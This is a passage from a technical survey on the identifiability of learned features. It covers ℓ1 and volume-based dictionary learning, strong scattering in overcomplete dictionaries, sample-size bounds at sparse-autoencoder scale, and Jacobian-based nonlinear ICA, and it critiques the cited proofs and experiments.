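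Garfinkle and Hillar extend this kind of stability to an unknown dictionary. They use only the lower half of the inequality, and only for combinations of supports that occur. If another dictionary fits the data to within a small enough error, its atoms, once reordered and rescaled, differ from the true ones by at most a constant times that error. The constant depends on the angles between the subspaces and is intractable to compute in general.

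Tolerating noise takes more dimensions than uniqueness alone. Almost every dictionary has a spark above 2s once the data have at least 2s dimensions, so 80 dimensions are enough for 40 active features, however many atoms there are. For random atoms to satisfy the restricted isometry property, the number of dimensions must be at least a constant times s log(k/s), according to the results that Hillar and Sommer cite. With 4,096 atoms and 40 non-zeros, s log(k/s) is about 185. Language models have enough dimensions for bounds of this size, but their features are not random directions. Because the property covers every sparse combination, a single pair of nearly parallel atoms is enough to ruin it, even if the two features never occur in similar inputs. (A later section covers a weaker version for sparse autoencoders, which depends on the data.)

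## Does volume still work when there are more features than dimensions?

Counting non-zeros can single out an overcomplete dictionary, but the proofs require as many as 10⁹⁸ data points. Newer work replaces the count with an ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, and adds a volume. This work began with complete dictionaries, where the proof is nearly the same as for the cube.

### Complete dictionaries

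Hu and Huang, in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, look for the factorisation that

minimises |det A|, subject to X = AS and every row of S having an ℓ1 norm of at most 1.

A row of S lists one feature's coefficients across the whole data set, so this constraint only fixes the feature's units, which are arbitrary. The ℓ1 ball discussed earlier limits the coefficients within each data point, which is a real assumption about the data. Here we don't need to know a polytope in advance.

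Suppose we have already scaled the true codes so that each row has an ℓ1 norm of exactly 1. Any rival has codes WS, and minimising its dictionary's volume again means maximising |det W|. A row w of W is allowed if the ℓ1 norm of wᵀS is at most 1. That norm equals the largest value of wᵀSθ over all lists θ of n numbers between −1 and 1, because the best θ simply matches the signs of wᵀS. So w is allowed exactly when its inner product with every point Sθ is at most 1. Sun and Huang, in *Improved Identifiability and Sample Complexity Analysis of Complete Dictionary Learning*, call the set of these points the cellular hull:

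cell(S) = {Sθ : every entry of θ is between −1 and 1}.

The allowed rows therefore form the polar of the cellular hull. The hull always lies inside the cube because each row of S has unit ℓ1 norm. Hu and Huang assume that the hull is also sufficiently scattered in the cube, the same condition as for latent vectors in a cube. The three steps of the cube proof then apply unchanged, and every solution gives the true dictionary and codes, up to order and scale. *BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition as an inequality, requiring the ℓ1 norm of vᵀS to be at least the length of v for every vector v, with equality only if v lies on an axis.

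An example with ten data points and two features shows how the condition favours sparse codes. Let the codes be three copies of (1, 0), three of (0, 1), two of (1, 1) and two of (1, −1). Each row has an ℓ1 norm of 7, so we divide it by 7. The cellular hull is then an octagon with corners (±1, ±3/7) and (±3/7, ±1). This is the octagon from the section on scatter, with t = 3/7 ≈ 0.43, just above the threshold of 0.414. The true basis has the largest determinant, and the basis turned by 45 degrees comes second with 0.98.

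If we remove one copy each of (1, 0) and (0, 1), t falls to 1/3 and the turned basis has the larger determinant, 1.125. The hull shrinks to a diamond when there are no one-feature points and fills the square when every point has one feature.

So the condition can hold even when some points are dense, which the theorems based on a strict limit on non-zeros don't allow. But the ℓ1 norm is only a proxy for the number of non-zeros, and the two can favour different bases. With six copies of each one-feature code and five of each two-feature code, the true codes have fewer non-zeros than the turned ones (32 against 34), but t is 0.375 and the volume criterion returns the turned basis.

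Earlier ℓ1 results were mostly local. For example, *Local Identifiability of ℓ1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2018) studies when the true dictionary has a lower ℓ1 objective than nearby dictionaries, which leaves open whether a distant dictionary has an even lower one. Hu and Huang's theorem compares the true dictionary with all alternatives. It also places no limit on how nearly parallel the atoms are, because the dictionary cancels out of the problem, as it did for polytopes.

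### How many points a complete dictionary needs

Checking the scatter condition for given codes is NP-hard in general, so Hu and Huang ask how often random codes satisfy it. In their model each coefficient is non-zero with probability p, independently of the others, and the non-zero values follow a normal distribution. They bound the probability of failure by

4 exp(k log k − np(1 − p)).

For fixed p, the number of points therefore only has to grow like k log k. Sun and Huang obtain the same growth rate in their paper on complete dictionaries for many other distributions of the non-zero values, including the Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than the normal distribution.

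The constants in the bound are not reliable. With 20 features, 1,000 points and p = 0.9, the formula gives a failure probability below one in a trillion, but Hu and Huang's algorithm recovered no dictionaries in that setting. The main reason is that the scatter condition itself typically fails when each feature is absent from only about 100 points. The last step of the proof uses a small error margin where the inequality requires a large one. The order k log k is better supported because the local results also give it.

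With fewer non-zeros (p = 0.5), and again with 20 features and 1,000 points, the algorithm reached the best possible score in all 100 trials, usually within seconds. Hu and Huang also tried three earlier algorithms that assume perpendicular atoms. None of them exactly recovered a general dictionary, even after the standard preprocessing step meant to make the atoms perpendicular.

### What changes when atoms outnumber dimensions

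The complete case relies on S′ = WS, which holds because X and S have the same row space. With more atoms than dimensions, X has rank m < k, so the data no longer determine the row space of the codes. Each code can also change by any vector that the dictionary maps to zero. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, this leaves 3,328 degrees of freedom per data point.

The two codes are now related by

S′ = WS + B,

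where the rows of B are perpendicular to the rows of S. Controlling W is no longer enough. The dictionary is not square either, so it has no determinant, though det(AAᵀ) still measures its volume, by adding up squared volumes as det(S′S′ᵀ) did for latent vectors. For the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the three pairs each span an area of 1, so det(AAᵀ) = 3.

Poe and colleagues leave overcomplete dictionaries to future work. Sun and Huang take them on in their 2025 paper, with a criterion that adds the two quantities instead of constraining one of them. It

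minimises ½ log det(AAᵀ) + max Σ d_c‖S_c‖₁, subject to X = AS,

where S_c is row c of the codes and the maximum is over weights d₁, …, d_k whose squares add up to m. The maximum equals √m times the square root of the sum of the squared row norms.

Making the atoms larger increases the volume but shrinks the codes, so the two terms trade off. Sun and Huang show that at the best scale the norm of row c equals its weight d_c, and that d_c² is the c-th diagonal entry of Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A. These entries always sum to m, so the second term equals m at the best scale. The objective values of two optimally scaled factorisations therefore differ only through the volumes of their dictionaries. For a complete dictionary every weight is 1, so the rows again have unit norm.

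### Strong scattering

To replace the unit ball, Sun and Huang use a larger set, B_m. Take k vectors q₁, …, q_k in m dimensions that are spread equally in every direction, in the sense that

q₁q₁ᵀ + … + q_kq_kᵀ = I.

For any unit vector p, we can list the cosines of the angles between p and each of the k vectors, counting a zero vector as cosine 0. B_m contains every list that can arise this way. The vectors can stand for the atoms of any dictionary, because the dictionary satisfies the equation after a change of coordinates that turns AAᵀ into the identity. When m = k, the vectors must be perpendicular unit vectors, so the cosines are the coordinates of p in that basis and B_m is the unit sphere.

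The codes are m-strongly scattered if, after each row is scaled to unit ℓ1 norm, their cellular hull contains B_m and touches its boundary only at lists of cosines for which p is parallel to one of the vectors. At least one cosine in such a list is 1 or −1, so the list is a point on a face of the cube.

With two dimensions and three atoms, the cube is three-dimensional. If the atoms are 120 degrees apart and p points along the first, the cosines are (1, −½, −½). Other arrangements give other points on the same face, and together they fill a disc of radius 1. The cellular hull must therefore cover a disc on every face of the cube, whereas a complete dictionary needs only the six face centres, which are the only points where the unit ball touches the cube.

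The proof then follows a familiar path. Let Q be the matrix whose rows are the vectors q_c for the true dictionary.

1. Strong scattering is meant to guarantee that, for each row w of W, the length of Qᵀw is at most the ℓ1 norm of the rival's corresponding row of codes.
2. The squares of the rival's row norms add up to m, so the squared entries of WQ add up to at most m.
3. The m eigenvalues of QᵀWᵀWQ therefore average at most 1, and so their product is at most 1. This replaces Hadamard's inequality, much as an average did for the ℓ1 ball.
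4. Since A = A′W, a product of at most 1 means that the rival's dictionary has at least as much volume as the true one.
5. If the volumes are equal, the touching condition leaves only rivals that reorder the atoms and flip signs.

### The dictionary is not the codes

Sun and Huang's theorem identifies only the dictionary. To identify the codes, they also require each true code to be the only one with the smallest weighted ℓ1 norm among the codes that reproduce its data point. The spark guarantees a unique sparsest code, but this is not enough.

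Even with a perfect dictionary, the code with the smallest ℓ1 norm can use the wrong features. This can happen with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), whose weights are equal and can be ignored. The two-feature codes found earlier for the data point (2, 1) were (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 2), which have ℓ1 norms of 3, 2 and 3. If the first two features produced the point, the code with the smallest norm uses the first and third instead, so an interpretability researcher relying on it would misidentify the features in this input.

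One sufficient condition again uses the mutual coherence μ. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) explain in *DB-KSVD* that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every code with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zeros. They combine this with a lower limit on μ, which exists because many vectors in few dimensions cannot all be close to perpendicular. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0325, so even the best possible dictionary is guaranteed to recover at most 15 active features. A sparse autoencoder with 40 active features is well over that limit. ℓ1 minimisation may still recover many such codes, because μ depends only on the pair of atoms furthest from perpendicular. But real dictionaries are also more coherent than the best possible one. Valentin and colleagues found that K-SVD, a classic dictionary-learning algorithm, produces highly coherent atoms unless modified.

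### One feature per data point

Strong scattering is far stronger than the condition for complete dictionaries, because it rules out any data point that uses two features. Sun and Huang, however, describe it as "slightly stronger".

If q₁ = q₂ = (1/√2, 0), q₃ = (0, 1) and p = (1, 0), the vectors satisfy the equation above and the cosines are (1, 1, 0). Flipping the sign of q₂ changes the cosines to (1, −1, 0). Both points are on the disc that the hull has to cover.

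Suppose the cellular hull contains (1, 1, 0), so that some θ with entries between −1 and 1 gives Sθ = (1, 1, 0). The first row of S has an ℓ1 norm of 1, so its inner product with θ can reach 1 only if θ matches the sign of the first feature wherever that feature is active. By the same reasoning, θ matches the sign of the second feature wherever the second is active. At any data point that contains both features, their coefficients must then have the same sign. But the hull also has to contain (1, −1, 0), which requires them to have opposite signs, so no data point can contain both features.

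The same construction works for any pair of features whenever there are more atoms than dimensions. We fill the remaining dimensions with perpendicular unit vectors and set any leftover atoms to zero. Every data point must therefore use at most one feature. The data then lie on k lines, and we could read off the atoms without using volume.

A weaker condition might be enough. The proof only uses the cosines of the true dictionary, while B_m includes those of every possible dictionary, and the extra ones force the codes apart. If the true atoms are not parallel, the hull doesn't need to contain both (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0).

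However, the first step of the proof would also need repair. It relies on a claim that, at the optimum, the extra part B leaves the ℓ1 norm of each row unchanged. The derivation omits the constraint that the rival's dictionary must map B to zero. The claim doesn't hold in general, because changing a code within the null space can lower its ℓ1 norm, as happened with (2, 1).

This also makes it hard to separate the dictionary from the codes. If other codes give a lower score with the true dictionary than the true codes do, the true pair is not the optimum. The true dictionary might still be part of the best pair, but we would have to prove that without assuming that the true codes score best. A general theorem for data points with several features would probably need some form of ℓ1 recovery from the start.

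### The sample bound at the scale of a sparse autoencoder

Sun and Huang also estimate how many data points random codes need to be strongly scattered. Their main estimate is of order (k²/m) log(k²/m). If we set the unknown constant to 1, this is about 218,000 data points for m = 768 and k = 4,096, far fewer than people use to train sparse autoencoders.

The printed bound on the probability of failure gives a different picture, because it also depends on s:

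4 exp((k/2) log(k²/m) − ns²m/k³).

For the exponent to be negative, n must exceed

½ (k/s)² (k²/m) log(k²/m).

With s = 40, the factor (k/s)² is about 10,500, which raises the requirement to 1.1 billion points. The headline figure omits this factor, but the omission is valid only if s grows in proportion to k. The theorem also requires s to be less than m, so the factor is at least 28 here, and even with 767 active features, the requirement would be about 3.1 million points.

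The definition of s is inconsistent as well. The formal model sets s randomly chosen features to zero, so s counts the zeros, and Sun and Huang's conference slides repeat this definition. The surrounding text uses s for the number of non-zeros, which is the only reading that fits the proof. If s counted the zeros, 40 active features would mean s = 4,056 and a requirement of about 111,000 points, but this would break the rule that s is less than m.

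A billion points would still be far fewer than 10⁹⁸, and Bricken and colleagues trained on eight billion. But if s is 2 or more, random codes almost always include data points with two active features, and a single such point violates strong scattering. More data makes this more certain, so the true probability of failure approaches one instead of zero. The proof fails where it chooses a positive error margin below a quantity proportional to (m/k)^(1/4) − 1. Sun and Huang call this quantity positive, but it is negative whenever k exceeds m.

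So neither 218,000 nor 1.1 billion is a usable estimate of how much data an overcomplete dictionary needs. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs when the data are noisy and the coefficients are normally distributed. This bound grows with the square of the number of atoms and in inverse proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio, so doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 atoms would quadruple it.

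### Experiments and algorithms

The theorem's condition is only sufficient, so the criterion may still work when the condition fails. Sun and Huang's one experiment on overcomplete dictionaries suggests that it can work well beyond the theorem. They generated 200 data points in 10 dimensions from 20 random atoms, with s = 5. After scaling every atom to length 1 and matching the recovered atoms to the true ones, they found a total squared error of about 10⁻⁸ over multiple runs. These codes are not strongly scattered, and 200 points is well below the roughly 1,200 the printed bound would require.

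The result is encouraging, but it covers only one small setting without noise, and Sun and Huang don't report how they chose the algorithm's starting point. If it was close to the true dictionary, the experiment only shows that the true dictionary scores better than nearby ones. They also don't compare the criterion with a plain ℓ1 penalty on the same data, so we can't tell how much the volume term contributed.

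The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best dictionary. It replaces the exact constraint X = AS with a penalty on the reconstruction error, then alternates between small improvements to the dictionary and to the codes, shrinking the codes towards zero each time it updates them. The problem is NP-hard, and Sun and Huang note that no known algorithm is sure to reach the global optimum. Two runs that stop at different local optima can return different dictionaries even when the best one is unique.

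Valentin and colleagues offer indirect evidence on whether this matters in practice. They scaled up K-SVD, which also alternates between codes and atoms, to millions of activations from language and image models. Their dictionaries scored about as well as those of established autoencoders on six measures from a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. They take this as a sign that autoencoders already find strong dictionary-learning solutions. But two methods can reach similar scores with different atoms, so the comparison is little evidence on whether either found a unique optimum.

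## Does the argument survive nonlinear mixing?

Every theorem so far assumes X = AS, so a feature adds the same direction to every data point that contains it. A more general model replaces the dictionary A with an unknown smooth function f. A latent vector s with k features produces the data point x = f(s), whose m coordinates are the observed variables. We assume that f maps different latent vectors to different data points.

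This model leaves far more freedom than the matrix W did, because we can now replace s with any smooth invertible function of s and adjust f to compensate. We also have to accept a weaker kind of uniqueness: at best, we can recover the features up to their order and an invertible function of each one. If a feature is a temperature, for example, we can't determine from the data whether to record it in degrees or on some uneven scale that rises with the temperature.

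### Why independence is not enough

If the mixing is linear, statistical independence usually makes the features unique, unless they are normally distributed. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, notes that a vector of independent standard normal features has the same distribution after any rotation, so the data can't determine its axes.

With nonlinear mixing, the exception covers every continuous distribution, because we can turn any continuous feature into a normal one. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) describes the resulting counterexample, which converts each feature to a standard normal one by matching percentiles, rotates the result, and converts back. For example, if two independent features are uniform between 0 and 1, the latent vector (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) after the conversion, (0.91, 0.91) after a 45-degree rotation, and (0.82,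 0.82) after converting back. The new features are again independent and uniform, but each mixes both originals.

The polytope criterion doesn't help here either. The new latent vectors fill the same square as the old ones and have the same distribution, so they span the same volume.

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) also cites an older construction by Darmois that yields independent features whatever process generated the data. The first feature is the percentile of the first observed variable. The second is the percentile of the second observed variable among data points that share the same value of the first, and so on. For images, the first feature would just be the brightness percentile of one pixel.

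### Three usual remedies

One remedy is side information, such as a class label or time stamp for each data point. The features then only have to be independent given the label, and changes in their distributions across labels reveal the axes. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, object that this requires many distinct labels, and that most such theorems need every feature to vary with the label. The second requirement excludes, for example, image content that stays the same when the style changes.

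Another remedy is to restrict f. Conformal maps, which preserve angles, allow a nearly unique answer, but in more than two dimensions they consist only of shifts, rotations, rescalings, reflections and inversions in a sphere. Manring and Huang allow a much broader class, the analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series near every point. To compensate, they assume that each feature's density has a kink, like the sharp peak of the Laplace distribution. An analytic function can't smooth away a kink, so the kinks of the learned features must line up with those of the true ones, which forces each learned feature to depend on a single true feature. They caution that analytic functions can approximate the percentile-and-rotation counterexample as closely as we like on a bounded region, so some distributions with limited range are identifiable in theory but not in practice.

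The remaining remedy concerns the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Its entry in row i and column j measures how much observed variable i changes when feature j changes slightly. Each column is the direction that a feature adds near one point, so it is a local version of an atom. Each row is the gradient of one observed variable.

Zheng, Ng and Zhang assume that many entries of the Jacobian are zero everywhere. For each feature, there must be a set of observed variables that have only that feature in common. This is close to Garfinkle and Hillar's requirement for sparse codes, with observed variables in place of data points. The features are then unique up to reordering and a one-variable function of each, provided that they are independent, that there are as many observed variables as features, and that the learned Jacobian has no more non-zero entries than the true one.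 Zheng and Zhang extend the theorem to data with more observed variables than features. The assumption is easier to satisfy for such data, since an image may have millions of pixels and only dozens of features.

Both theorems also require each observed variable's gradient to vary enough to span all the features that affect it. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so it fails this test as soon as one observed variable depends on two features. The proofs rely on nonlinearity rather than merely tolerating it. (A later section covers networks whose training makes the representation linear in the latent variables.)

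### Diverse influence

Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, need neither zeros in the Jacobian nor independent features. They apply the scatter condition to the Jacobian's rows. At each latent vector s, the m gradients are m points in k-dimensional space. Nguyen and Fu call the influence of the features sufficiently diverse if these points are sufficiently scattered in a weighted ℓ1 ball,

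|y₁|/w₁(s) + … + |y_k|/w_k(s) ≤ 1,

where the positive weights may change with s.

With two features and both weights equal to 1, the ball is a diamond, and the hull of the gradients must contain a disc of radius 0.71. Eight observed variables with gradients (±0.8, ±0.2) and (±0.2, ±0.8) satisfy the condition. All eight depend on both features, so the Jacobian has no zeros. If the gradients used 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the disc would extend slightly outside the hull and the condition would fail.

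The gradients can also vary from point to point. For example, the observed variable

x = (s₁ + s₂)/2 + 0.3 sin(s₁ − s₂)

has partial derivatives that always add up to 1. Its gradient slides along one side of the diamond, between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), as the latent vector changes.

To find the features, Nguyen and Fu train an encoder g, which maps data to latent vectors, and a decoder f̂, which maps them back. Their criterion, Jacobian volume maximisation, is to

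maximise the average of log det(JᵀJ), subject to f̂(g(x)) = x for every data point and every row of J having an ℓ1 norm of at most C.

J is the decoder's Jacobian at g(x). The constant C is arbitrary because it only sets the features' units.

For a linear decoder, J is the dictionary, so this criterion maximises the dictionary's volume, whereas the earlier polytope criterion minimised it. The two differ because the polytope now contains the rows of the dictionary instead of the codes, and observed variables take the place of data points. The latent vectors can therefore have almost any distribution, including one with dependent features.

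By Nguyen and Fu's theorem, if the influence is sufficiently diverse at every latent vector, every solution recovers the features up to their order and an invertible function of each one.

### From one point to the whole space

Let h be the function that takes the true features to the learned ones, so h(s) = g(f(s)). Since f(s) = f̂(h(s)), the chain rule gives

J_f(s) = J_f̂(h(s)) J_h(s).

Each learned gradient is therefore W(s) times the true one, where W(s) is the inverse transpose of J_h(s). At any single point, this is the linear problem. In units where the weights and C are all 1, the true gradients are sufficiently scattered in the ℓ1 ball, and the constraint keeps the learned gradients inside it. The polar proof for that ball then shows that |det W(s)| is at most 1, with equality only if W(s) reorders the features and flips signs.

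This is how the criterion rules out the rotated uniform features. At the centre of the square, J_h is exactly a 45-degree rotation. It turns the gradient (0.8, 0.2) into one with entries of size 0.71 and 0.42, which sum to 1.13. We must divide the gradients by 1.13 to satisfy the constraint, and |det W| drops to 0.78.

The objective is an average over all latent vectors, so the proof also needs one solution that reaches the bound at every vector. Nguyen and Fu construct it by stretching each feature separately until its weight is constant. This works only if each weight w_j depends on feature j alone, which the theorem doesn't assume. In a photograph, for example, brighter light increases the effect of an object's colour on every pixel, so the weight for colour depends on the lighting. In such cases no solution reaches the bound at every vector, and the proof doesn't establish which solution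 is best.

When the construction works, J_h(s) has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column at every point. Because J_h is continuous and invertible, these entries stay in the same positions throughout any connected region of latent vectors. A non-zero entry would have to fade to zero before another could replace it in its row, and at that point J_h would not be invertible. Each learned feature therefore depends on the same single true feature across the whole region, and cannot follow colour in one part and size in another. If the latent vectors came in two separate clusters, this argument would allow the features to be ordered differently in each.

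### How many observed variables the theorem needs

The earlier count of data points for the ℓ1 ball now applies to observed variables. Nguyen and Fu point out that at least 2k are necessary. With exactly 2k, each observed variable must depend on a single feature, and half of the variables must be mirror images of the other half. We could then read the features off the data without any criterion.

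A Jacobian without zeros needs at least k × 2ᵏ observed variables, which is 8 for two features and 160 for five. Nguyen and Fu argue that the condition becomes easier to meet as the number of observed variables, m, grows, because random gradients fill more of the ball. But as with the cube, points drawn from a smooth distribution almost never land on a face, so gradients drawn this way approach the condition without meeting it at any finite m.

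This theorem needs at least twice as many observed variables as features, so it excludes overcomplete dictionaries, which have more features than observed variables. Activations with 768 dimensions could have at most 384 features under the theorem, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms would need at least 8,192 dimensions. The sparse-Jacobian theorems and Manring and Huang's result also exclude overcomplete dictionaries, because they need at least as many observed variables as features. Manring and Huang give this as one reason their method differs from sparse autoencoders.

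### When the condition holds only at some points

A second theorem by Nguyen and Fu requires diverse influence at only N latent vectors, and adds five regularity conditions:

1. The encoder is flexible enough to represent the true inverse of f.
2. The true function f, the learned encoder and the one-variable functions all have bounded slopes.
3. At each of the N points, every wrong order of the features produces an error of at least some γ > 0.
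4. Small neighbourhoods of the N points join up into one connected region, where the learned volume is optimal.
5. The odds that a latent vector falls in this region exceed G_max/G_min. These constants limit how sensitive the log volume is to the network's parameters: moving the parameters a distance δ must change it by at least G_min δ and at most G_max δ, at every latent vector.

The average error then shrinks roughly as 1/√N. However, ordinary neural networks can't satisfy the fifth condition. Swapping two hidden neurons together with their connections changes the parameters but not the function, so the volume stays the same and G_min would have to be zero. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the networks that Nguyen and Fu train.

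Neither theorem covers gradients that only nearly meet the condition. In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) bound the error when a different assumption nearly holds. They use data from several labelled domains, such as digits in different colours, and assume that small changes in content and in style move the data in perpendicular directions. Content and style are then each unique as a block, though the individual features within a block are not. If the directions are up to an angle ξ away from perpendicular, the recovered content is still free of style, and the amount of content that leaks into the recovered style is at most proportional to sin ξ.

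### Tests with known features

Nguyen and Fu tested Jacobian volume maximisation on three artificial mixtures. Mixture A is a linear mixture of dependent, normally distributed features. Mixture B is the same kind of mixture with a cosine distortion added to each observed variable. Mixture C uses random neural networks, altered so that half of the observed variables each depend mainly on a single feature. The tests ranged from two features with 30 observed variables to five features with 60.

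The alternatives were a plain autoencoder, one with an ℓ1 penalty on the Jacobian, and one that favours perpendicular Jacobian columns. The table shows R² averaged over ten trials, where R² measures how well a flexible regression predicts each true feature from its learned counterpart.

| Mixture | Features | Volume | Sparse Jacobian | Perpendicular columns | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
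| A | 5 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| B | 2 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| B | 5 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| C | 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| C | 5 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The volume criterion's lead grows with the number of features. But Nguyen and Fu designed the mixtures to satisfy its assumption, at least approximately, and they tuned every method on separate data with known features, which is impossible when the true features are unknown.

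A further test kept three features in Mixture C and reduced the number of observed variables.

| Observed variables | Volume | Sparse Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The volume criterion does worse with fewer observed variables, as the theory predicts, and with ten it scores below the sparse-Jacobian method. That difference is small compared with the variation between trials, which is about 0.12 to 0.17. The averages are also rough, since the sparse-Jacobian method scored 0.71 in the main comparison and 0.80 here, both times with 40 observed variables.

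The gene-regulation test is more convincing because Nguyen and Fu didn't design the mixing function to meet their condition. They simulated 20,000 cells in which five transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off, control 178 genes. They took the links between factors and genes from a database of known interactions in mice and added weaker random links. Each learned feature had an R² near 1 with one transcription factor and near 0 with the others. The average correlation with the true features was also close to 1, compared with 0.66 for the sparse-Jacobian method and 0.57 for the plain autoencoder. Still, the setting is favourable, with many more genes than factors and strong links of both signs.

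In images of handwritten digits, where the true features are unknown, increasing one of the ten learned features made a 3 look more like a 9. Other features had no clear meaning, and changing them sometimes distorted the image.

### What remains recoverable under weaker assumptions

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, ask what the data still determine when full recovery is impossible. They drop the independence assumption and allow any pattern of zeros in the true Jacobian, but still require gradients to vary enough. They again look for a decoder whose Jacobian has no more non-zero entries than the true one.

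Under these assumptions, the pattern of zeros is unique up to the order of the features. We can therefore learn which observed variables share a feature even if we can't recover the feature itself.

A second theorem compares two groups of observed variables, such as the pixels of two objects in a photograph. The lighting affects both groups, while each object's colour affects only its own pixels. According to the theorem, the shared features and those specific to each object never mix with one another. Under a further theorem, if enough such comparisons separate every feature from all the others, each feature is unique up to order and a one-variable function.

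Part of this claim is too strong. Let z₁ be a colour and z₂ the lighting, and suppose that

x₁ = z₁ + z₁³ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂.

If we replace z₁ with z₁ + z₂ and adjust the function to match, x₁ still depends on both features and x₂ on only one. The data and the pattern of zeros stay the same, but the new "colour" includes the lighting. Requiring independent features would exclude this alternative, since z₁ + z₂ depends on z₂, but the theorem doesn't require independence. The older sparse-Jacobian condition also excludes the example, because no set of observed variables has only z₁ in common.

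The proof does support a weaker rule, that a learned feature can absorb another feature only if the other affects every observed variable that the first one does. A learned colour feature can therefore absorb the lighting, but not the other way round. The tennis and Nadal example showed the same asymmetry in sparse codes.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* reports that, in simulations, the learned features correlated strongly with the true ones when the pattern of zeros was varied enough, and weakly when every observed variable depended on every feature. These tests used a variational autoencoder, whose usual prior treats the features as independent, so they may not reveal the gap in the theorem. On Shapes3D, a standard set of artificial images, penalising non-zeros in the Jacobian raised one measure of separation between features from 0.48 to 0.58, while penalising the size of the codes left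 it at 0.48. Gains on other data sets and models were mostly smaller, and a few scores fell.

This approach cannot separate the features when the Jacobian has no zeros, because every feature then affects the same observed variables. Nguyen and Fu can still separate them by using the sizes of the influences, but only if those sizes meet the exact scatter condition.

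## What else do the proofs assume, and can it be checked?

The volume proofs make three assumptions beyond linear mixing, the right shape and widely spread data. They begin by writing any rival's latent vectors as S′ = WS, where W is a square matrix. For this step, the rival must fit the data exactly, the true atoms must be linearly independent, and the rival must have the true number of features, k. Exact fit and independent atoms ensure that S, S′ and X have the same row space. The right k makes W square, so it has a determinant.

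The last step compares W with the identity matrix, and it applies only if W has the largest possible determinant. The theorems therefore also assume that an algorithm has found the global optimum of a nonconvex problem.

### One feature too many

Suppose that a single true feature, with atom a, takes the values 1, 0, 0 and −1 at four data points, and that latent values must lie between −1 and 1. If we assume one feature, determinant maximisation recovers it, up to sign. If we assume two, we could keep the true feature and give the other an atom of zero. The objective is then at most 8. Splitting the true atom into two copies of a/2 does better:

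| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True feature | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| First learned feature | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second learned feature | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The fit is exact, and the objective is 16, the maximum for any four points in the square. But neither learned feature is the true one. At points 2 and 3, where the true feature is absent, both learned features are at full strength and cancel each other out.

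The proof can't exclude this answer because W is now a 2 by 1 matrix. The two sets of latent vectors are now related by S′ = WS + B, where the dictionary maps B to zero, as it did for overcomplete dictionaries. Here B contains the vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which add volume without changing the data.

Minimising the dictionary's volume fails differently when the number of features is set too high. Any k + 1 atoms in the k-dimensional space of the data span zero volume, so volume can't distinguish between exact fits that use k + 1 atoms. Practical versions can still handle the extra features. *Sum-of-norms regularized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2024) describes an audio experiment with three sources in which a minimum-volume method, run with seven features, set the codes of the redundant ones to zero. With too few features, there is no exact fit.

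If the fit is exact and the atoms are independent, k is the rank of X. Noise raises the rank, so the analyst has to estimate k. According to *Automatic Model-Order Selection for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Column ℓ2,0 Regularization* (2026), discarding small singular values takes little computation but assumes a particular noise model, and it estimates a rank instead of counting non-negative components. Bayesian methods can infer k along with the factors, but the analyst has to specify probability distributions for them. The sum-of-norms method doesn't need k, but it needs a penalty weight, so the analyst still makes a choice that affects the number of features.

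### Dependent atoms

In some data sets, the atoms can't be linearly independent. A camera that records three wavelengths gives each material a spectrum of three numbers, and any four such spectra are linearly dependent. The volume det(AᵀA) is then zero for every choice of four atoms, so it can't be used to rank the choices.

A common remedy is to minimise log det(AᵀA + δI) for a small positive δ. When the atoms are linearly dependent, each zero singular value of A contributes a constant log δ, but the other singular values contribute more the larger they are. The penalty therefore still favours atoms that span little volume in the dimensions they occupy, so the sum-of-norms paper's claim that it carries no information in this case is too strong. Leplat, Ang and Gillis use minimum volume in this setting in *Minimum-volume Rank-deficient Nonnegative matrix factorizations*, and give multispectral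 images, which have few wavelengths, as an application.

*Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a guarantee for dependent atoms, using a method that searches for faces containing many data points instead of minimising a volume. Abdolali and colleagues summarise its main requirement as k data points on each face, plus some mild conditions. In a test with four atoms of rank 3, the volume method did almost as well as the face-based method at purity levels of 0.7 and 0.8, where purity caps the share of a data point that can come from one atom.

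Finding the atoms doesn't make the codes unique in this case. If the four atoms are the corners of a square, its centre is an equal mixture of either pair of opposite corners.

### Noise can remove an atom

Noisy data usually have no exact factorisation with k features. Barbarino and colleagues therefore allow each data point an error of up to ε and choose the dictionary with the smallest volume that fits within this tolerance. But the tolerance can eliminate features. Suppose two atoms are 2ε apart and all the data lie on the segment between them. Every data point is then within ε of the midpoint, so we can move both atoms there and reduce the volume to zero.

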